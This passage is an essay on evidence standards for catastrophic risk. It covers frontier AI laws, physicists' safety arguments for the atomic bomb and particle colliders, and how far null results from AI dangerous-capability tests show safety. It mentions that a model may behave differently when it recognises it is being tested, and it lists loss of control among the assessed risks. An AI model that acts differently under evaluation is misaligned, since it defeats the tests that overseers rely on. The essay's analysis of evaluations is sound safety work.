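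The vagueness matters less than it seems to, because a company's main duties depend on size, not on evidence that its model is dangerous. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies have to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". The states have therefore left the choice of evidential threshold to the developers. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

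The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It defines a "systemic risk" partly by a model's actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the most capable models can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign.

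The code names four risks that signatories always have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for others. The code requires no prior evidence of the four named risks before an assessment, so a developer can't skip the cyberattack assessment just because earlier tests found nothing. Developers set their own criteria for deciding whether the risk they find is acceptable, but they have to justify those criteria.

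| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects |
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and assessments, and report incidents, usually within 15 days | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
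| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |

Illinois has also enacted such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all of the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also want to override them, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

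### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden companies to release a large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and convened a group of experts. SB 53 is meant to implement the group's report. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, with a focus on transparency.

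In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), several of those experts make the wider case that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who study the models in good faith.

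In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that calls for "evidence-based policy" can be used to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s by calling for more evidence. A high evidential standard also favours action on familiar, easily measured harms, which leave more evidence than unprecedented ones. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to publish. The paper concludes that regulation should begin by making evidence easier to obtain, and lists 15 goals, such as registering models, having outsiders assess them and protecting whistleblowers.

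The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both recommend that governments require more information now. Their proposals resemble the EPA's power to order tests. The harder disagreement is over whether a probability of catastrophe can justify restrictions.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the first paper, and Sayash Kapoor reject three ways of estimating such a probability. They argue that there is no suitable class of similar past events to take a frequency from, and no theory to calculate from like the one for asteroid impacts. The third way is expert judgement, but they say nobody can check whether forecasters are good at predicting events that have never happened. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts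 and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates. They favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

They are right that a law should not depend on whether the answer is 3% or 0.38%. But their objection applies equally to anyone who cites a low estimate as a reason to relax. Nor does it show that governments need a probability to justify restrictions. The Council based its virginiamycin ban on a described mechanism, laboratory and field evidence, and the modest burden of precaution, and the court did not require a probability. An AI regulator could argue in the same way for a limited restriction, such as keeping a model's most dangerous abilities from unvetted users. Halting development would be much harder to justify this way,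 because the burden would be far larger.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell have the stronger argument about unprecedented harms, but collecting evidence helps only if someone has to act on it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, bad test results could lead the EPA to restrict a chemical. California and New York have enacted something like the Act's testing stage, but not the restrictions that could follow. If a company's published assessment showed that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, neither law would itself give a regulator the power to stop the release. The Senate negotiators' proposal would add that power, and its drafters would have to decide how much evidence of danger the government needs before using it.

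## How well can a theoretical argument rule a catastrophe out?

A few times since the 1940s, physicists have had to show that an experiment would not destroy the world, whereas regulators usually ask whether there is enough evidence that something is dangerous. The physicists could not run the experiment to find out, so they had to rule the catastrophe out, which means showing to a stated standard that the hazard is absent. They used calculations and some evidence from nature. Few people who face this task will have better calculations or evidence, because the physics was unusually well understood.

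### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found that igniting the atmosphere was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

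Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that fusion can spread through air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Fast electrons cause the main loss by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor". As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

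"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. It assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most the reaction could yield, and estimated the chance of fusion from the full size of the nuclei. Even then, the safety factor, which is the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, never fell below about 1.6. It fell that low only at around 100 billion degrees, whereas a real bomb heats the air to a few million degrees.

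The 1946 report still left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than the one analysed, as Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. It also recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this, and found that fusion was less likely than assumed in 1946.

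Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says that physicists knew before the first test that ignition was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke say that nobody could call it impossible without measurements. The second account fits the evidence available in July 1945 better, although the safety margin was very large. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe pointed out that the centres of ordinary stars are much hotter than the material around an exploding bomb, so nuclear reactions must be rarer near the bomb than in stars.

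None of these arguments gives a probability. But a magazine reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report, and Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up. Such a calculation shows that ignition can't happen if its assumptions hold, but not how likely they are to hold.

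### The cosmic-ray argument

The next big scare concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *Scientific American* that the collider might produce "strangelets". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes.

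Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, strange quarks, and a strangelet would be a small lump of it. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a disaster:

- strange matter is stable outside the enormous pressure of a star's core;
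- very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter;
- the lumps have a negative charge, so that they attract atomic nuclei and absorb them;
- a collider can make one.

If all four conditions held, a strangelet might grow until it had consumed the Earth. The reviewers considered each one unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, and the collisions are extremely hot, so they would be very unlikely to produce one.

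They also had an argument from nature:

1. Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that cross space at close to the speed of light. They have been striking the Moon for about 5 billion years.
2. In that time, iron nuclei have hit iron in the lunar surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times at energies that earlier accelerators had reached. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years.
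3. If any of the lunar collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be strange matter.
4. The chance of disaster per collision is therefore unlikely to be much more than one divided by the number of lunar collisions. Multiplying by RHIC's collisions gives a bound on the total risk.

People reason this way from any long run of tests without a failure. The inference depends on whether the tests resemble the case in question, and the lunar collisions differ from RHIC's in important ways. The reviewers allowed for strangelets breaking up in the lunar soil by counting only one collision in a million. They then calculated the bound for four kinds of collision.

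| Lunar collisions counted | Number, after allowing for break-up | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 in 50 billion |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at the older energy | 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | None |

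The bound weakens as the natural collisions become more like RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggested that strangelets would be easier to make at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough. That is a good physical reason, but the most reassuring figure therefore depends on theory as well as on the Moon's survival.

A worse problem was that cosmic rays hit lunar nuclei that are standing still, so any strangelet produced would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae.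 Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. The resulting upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC was 1 in 50 million.

This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest near a collider but decay long before a star could form around it. Jaffe and colleagues considered that contrived, and the head-on objection to the lunar bound bizarre. But they conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They argued that these assumptions weaken the bounds without making strangelets any more likely, and that a disaster would require several well-supported theoretical arguments to fail together. This is a reasonable defence of RHIC, but the Moon and stars could not fully provide the reassurance independent of theory that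 people had sought from them.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

The reviewers also considered vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might start a change to a more stable one. That change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. The updated figure is about 10<sup>47</sup> for iron nuclei. None started vacuum decay, so the risk from RHIC looked negligible.

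Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our own survival can't by itself show that such disasters are rare. If vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, nearly all planets would be gone, but any observers would still be on a surviving planet and could count as many harmless particle collisions as they would if vacuum decay were rare.

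For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on objects whose destruction we could have survived and observed. Planets from Mercury to Neptune have kept their ordinary form for 4.6 billion years, and some stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, because the decay would reach us at the same moment as the light from it.

Tegmark and Bostrom use the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike a region at random about once every τ years, its chance of escaping for t years is e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. If τ were 1 billion years, a region would be about 20 times as likely to last 6 billion years as 9 billion, so most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Combining this with estimates of when habitable planets formed, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such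 disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. They also took from the Brookhaven review that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which gave an upper bound of one in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators.

Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, calls the argument from the Earth's age a fundamental error. A planet has to survive only from the time it forms, so if strangelets destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive for a given time as one that forms early. The formation date matters only for disasters that could also prevent a planet from forming. Vacuum decay is one of these, so Tegmark and Bostrom's bound on it may still hold, and it is the case for which they most need the argument.

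Kent's other objection weakens their figure for accelerators more. Under the Brookhaven review's more cautious assumptions, natural disasters might be only about ten times as frequent as accelerator ones, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with one in a trillion.

### Kent's objection to the published bounds

A risk of 1 in 50 million is similar to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Kent multiplied it by the number of people alive at the time, about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The weakest numerical bound from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent thought RHIC would clearly never have received permission if people had known it would kill exactly 120 members of the public. If people should be at least as averse to a small chance of killing everyone as to the equivalent number of certain deaths,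 the 1 in 50 million bound was not good enough on its own.

Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk may be zero, and he thinks it is zero if present theory is right. He asked whether the bounds could reassure people without help from theory, as the physicists had suggested. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were exactly at their bound, running it that long would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such descriptions after Kent criticised them, and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

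Nobody else had decided this in advance either. As Kent understood it, the US government authorised the experiments on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the approval after the revision. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Yet this is an ordinary step in risk analysis, and without something like it nobody can compare a risk to the whole world with a risk to a few people.

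Kent based a suggested standard on British rules for nuclear waste, which treat a yearly risk above one in a million as too high even if the accident would kill only about five people. Scaling this limit to the world's population lowers it to about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year. Counting the future generations who would never live lowers it further, to about 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that everyone alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

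Kent's scaling leaves out the benefits of the experiment, which he admits could justify a looser limit. A limit of 10<sup>−22</sup> may also be unusable, since it is hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is so low. But his criticism of the procedure doesn't depend on any particular number. If the same physicists calculate a bound and then judge whether it is small enough, they may accept whatever bound they could get.

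### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report tells readers how likely the catastrophe is if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask how likely it is once we allow for mistakes in the argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

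P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000. The total is

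P(X) = 10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>.

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the total would still be about one in a million even if the report had ruled the catastrophe out entirely, as the Los Alamos argument nearly did.

Ord and colleagues look for evidence on how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into three parts, each of which can fail:

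- Calculation. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation is reasonable for risk assessments.
- Model. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8, because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
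- Theory. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside.

The supernova argument for RHIC takes around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was supposed to bound.

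Medical retractions are a poor guide to theoretical physics, and many errors would not change a paper's conclusion, so the true rate of serious flaws in safety arguments could be well below 1 in 1,000. But it would have to be thousands of times lower before the example's reported risk of one in a billion could be taken at face value. In a real case from the collider debate, RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety review had overlooked the survival problem.

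Analysts apply de minimis thresholds, such as the cut-off at Yucca Mountain, to probabilities they have calculated. If the chance that they left out something important is larger than the cut-off, a result below the cut-off does not show that the overall risk is below it.

### Would this make every small probability suspect?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though every argument could be flawed. Without a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, not dropping a pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. Hansson gives much the same answer for the bridge between Sweden and Denmark.

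Lotteries are a better test because people rightly trust some very small probabilities. Suppose a ticket has a calculated 1 in 14 million chance of winning, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this calculation is wrong. Even if it is wrong, the real chance is unlikely to be much better than, say, one in a million. The formula then gives about 1 in 13.8 million, so the possible mistake hardly changes the estimate. A possible error raises a small probability substantially only if the event would be much more likely when the argument fails.

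The table applies this to the report that put the risk at one in a billion, assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The results depend on the first column, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. In their example for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overconfident to assume this without further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the final assessment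 of the LHC's risk.

This estimate may be too pessimistic. If a safety argument fails, the probability of disaster is the one we had reason to assign without it. For a disaster that needs four separate unlikely conditions, that could be far below 0.15%. The direction of likely errors matters too. At Los Alamos, replacing the assumed fusion rate with a measured one made ignition look less likely, because the physicists had deliberately set the rate too high. Only something they had left out altogether could have made ignition a real danger, but skilled physicists do leave things out, as Castle Bravo showed. The formula is therefore most worrying when an argument has a narrow safety margin and concerns a poorly understood process.

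Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the reported probability of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that the probability is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Several arguments instead of one

A second argument helps if it can hold when the first one fails. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which has three layers of argument against the fear that the LHC would create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Several theories imply that such a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably also keep its electric charge. In that case, charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. If that argument failed too,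 the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three rely on the same false assumption, the chance that they fail together is at least 1 in 10,000. Kent warned about this problem in the RHIC case, where the bounds from the Moon and stars used some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments. A third argument therefore adds much less assurance if it comes from the same theory as the first two.

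Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that researchers test a model's predictions of smaller, more common accidents where possible. They suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. Kent proposes that people with no stake in the experiment conduct the debate, long before the experiment is due to start. He thought that further theoretical research, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds at RHIC a great deal.

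## When does finding no sign of danger count as evidence of safety?

Nobody could test whether a collider would destroy the Earth, so physicists had to argue from theory and from the survival of the Moon. An AI developer can test its models, and may then report that it found "no evidence" of a dangerous capability. That phrase covers three very different situations:

- nobody looked for the danger;
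- someone looked, but with a test that would probably have missed it;
- someone looked with a test that would probably have found it.

A null result is strong evidence of safety only if the test would probably have found the danger. For example, when a medical trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. General questions about quality of life can't replace a search for particular kinds of harm.

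### Comparing likelihoods

The philosopher Elliott Sober used the Law of Likelihood to examine the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first makes the observation more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. If a successful attack in testing is more probable when a model is dangerous, then a failed attack must be more probable when the model is safe. A null result is therefore at least slight evidence of safety, provided the test had some chance of finding the danger. Sober thinks the slogan is better understood as the claim that absence of evidence is typically not much evidence of absence.

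One of his examples is the search for fossils intermediate between two living species. Suppose biologists have a 2% chance of finding one if the species share an ancestor, and no chance if they don't. The probability of finding nothing is then 98% if the species share an ancestor and 100% if they don't, so finding nothing is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

A reply to Sober interprets the slogan differently, as the claim that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. This fits many disputes about AI. Two people who disagree about how good a test is will draw different conclusions from the same null result, and there may be no agreed figure for the test's quality that would resolve their disagreement.

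### What a null result does to a 5% suspicion

Suppose the company with the new AI model initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model could carry out the very damaging cyberattack. If the model has this ability, the company's test has an 80% chance of detecting it. For now, assume that a model without the ability always passes.

Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Fifty have the ability, and the test catches 40 of them and misses 10. The other 950 all pass. Of the 960 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, which is about 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any starting probability P and detection rate d:

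P(dangerous | null result) = P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)].

| Test | Detection rate | Chance of the ability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| Weak | 20% | 4% |
| Moderate | 50% | 2.6% |
| Good | 80% | 1% |
| Excellent | 98.1% | 0.1% |

In the earlier cost calculation, the stronger safeguards were worth buying if the chance of an attack was above 0.1%. If someone would certainly use the ability once it existed, the remaining 1% chance that it exists is ten times this threshold. The company should then still buy the safeguards, unless the test had a detection rate of at least about 98%. If the chance that anyone would use the ability is only 5%, as before, the threshold for the ability itself rises to 2%. Any test with a detection rate above about 61% is then good enough, including the 80% test. Whether the null result justifies skipping the safeguards therefore depends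 on how likely the company thinks it is that someone would use the ability.

Kaur (2026) generalizes this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A null result has to reduce the odds of danger enough that the expected loss from releasing an unsafe model is no greater than that from delaying a safe one. The test therefore has to be more informative when missing a danger would do more harm.

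Assuming that safe models always pass simplifies the arithmetic, but it isn't always realistic. A test's practice network might be so easy to break into that the test also flags models that couldn't break into a real one. In one of Kaur's examples, a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Passing it would lower the company's suspicion that its model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.6%. If the test flagged 90% of both kinds, passing it would leave the suspicion at 5%.

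Several tests together can be sensitive enough even if no single one is. Three independent tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models would together miss only 0.8% of them, well within what the company needs. But tests that use the same poor instructions or lack the same tool may all miss the same dangerous models, just as safety arguments that share a false assumption can all fail together.

The detection rate is the hardest number to get. Kaur proposes estimating it with a positive control, a model that testers already know has the ability. If the test detects the ability in the control only half the time, a null result on a new model deserves much less trust. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Even a good result on the control can mislead if the new model behaves differently when it recognises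 a test.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Testers often know how many times a model tried and failed, even if they don't know the detection rate. If each attempt has a probability r of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

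If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success per attempt is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 failures and no successes, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures with no successes.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Average successes in a million later attempts, if the rate is at the bound |
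|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 95% describes the method, not the chance that the true rate is below 1%, which also depends on what people knew before the test. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a run of 300 failures would happen at most about 5% of the time. Like the collider bounds, the 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that regulators tell companies to use the rule of three for some side effects that nobody saw in trials, and that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

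Independence is usually the weakest assumption. Testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts count as roughly 88 independent ones. This approximation would raise the bound from 1% to more than 3%. Kaur counts an expert's hundred attempts as a single trial if each attempt is based on how the model responded to the last.

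It can be hard to work out n from developers' reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts per challenge, depending on difficulty. These counts can't go into the formula as if they were independent trials. Some claims of 0% came with no count, so a reader can't tell whether they mean no successes or a small number rounded down.

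### A success rate is not the chance that a capability exists

A bound of "at most 1% per attempt" limits how often a model succeeds under particular conditions. It does not mean there is at most a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, because that chance describes how uncertain people are about whether the model has the capability. A model that breaks into a power grid once in every 500 attempts definitely has the capability, although its success rate is only 0.2%.

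To work out how much a run of failed attempts should lower its suspicion that a model is dangerous, the company has to decide what success rate would count as dangerous. Suppose it chooses 1% per attempt. A model at that rate would succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts about 95% of the time, so 300 failures would reduce a 5% suspicion to about 0.3%. About 400 failures would bring it below 0.1%. But if a rate of 0.1% would be dangerous, such a model would succeed at least once in 300 attempts only 26% of the time, and 300 failures would reduce the suspicion only to about 3.8%. The lower the success rate that counts as dangerous, the weaker the evidence of safety from 300 failures.

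Whether a low success rate can be ignored depends on how many attempts people will make. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer would give one a day, on average, if it handled a million queries a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million independent attempts, all of them failures. The company's risk depends on how many people will seriously attempt the cyberattack, which is far smaller than the number of messages the model receives. If attackers make 10,000 serious attempts and the success rate is 0.1%, the company should still expect about ten successes.

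The type of attempt matters as well as the number. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows only that the tests differ from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer than ordinary queries to what attackers would write. But without reason to think that the test resembles real attempts, a low success rate in the test gives no upper bound on the success rate after release.

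### Testing for absence

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. With a small enough sample they will rarely find any, and a careless reader may take "no significant effect" to mean the model is safe. A developer could then get a reassuring result by running a poor test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a statistical test for absence in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The evaluator sets a safety threshold p<sub>0</sub>, runs n independent trials and counts the model's successes, k. The evaluator may conclude that the true success rate is below p<sub>0</sub> only if k or fewer successes would be improbable for a model whose rate is p<sub>0</sub>. The test is one-sided because only unusually few successes count towards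 safety. The paper derives exact versions for small samples and power curves, which show how likely a test is to clear a model whose true rate is below the threshold.

With a threshold of a 1% success rate and a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, clearing a model takes 299 trials if it never succeeds and 473 if it succeeds once. A test with 50 trials can't clear any model at this threshold, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would quite likely fail all 50.

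Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version. After each trial, the evaluator compares how well the results so far fit a dangerous success rate and a safe one, and stops when one fits much better. If the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average, which matters when each trial is an expensive attempt at a long cyberattack. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good would clear too many dangerous models.

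The paper also covers tests of many capabilities at once. Suppose an evaluator tests ten capabilities, all exactly at the danger threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly clears it is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten would have to meet a 0.5% standard. At a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of clean trials required per capability from 299 to 528. The paper's other correction, due to Simes, ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard to each one down the list, so it is less demanding when many results support the same conclusion.

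*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks in studies of whether an AI system makes people better at causing harm. Researchers in those studies usually have to show that there is an effect, so a stricter standard makes danger harder to report. This warning is compatible with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's advice, because in their test a stricter standard makes it harder to claim safety. The paper also recommends replacing claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which require researchers to show that any effect is too small to matter.

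Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered. These evaluations reported that a capability was absent, but they had too little data to support that finding at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Kaur audited eight widely used sets of test questions, which contain between 250 and 2,100 questions each. Seven are large enough for a result with no harmful answers to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% standard, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. Kaur concludes that such tests work well for common harms, but that it is a mistake to cite them as evidence about rare ones.

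### Forecasting failures too rare to see

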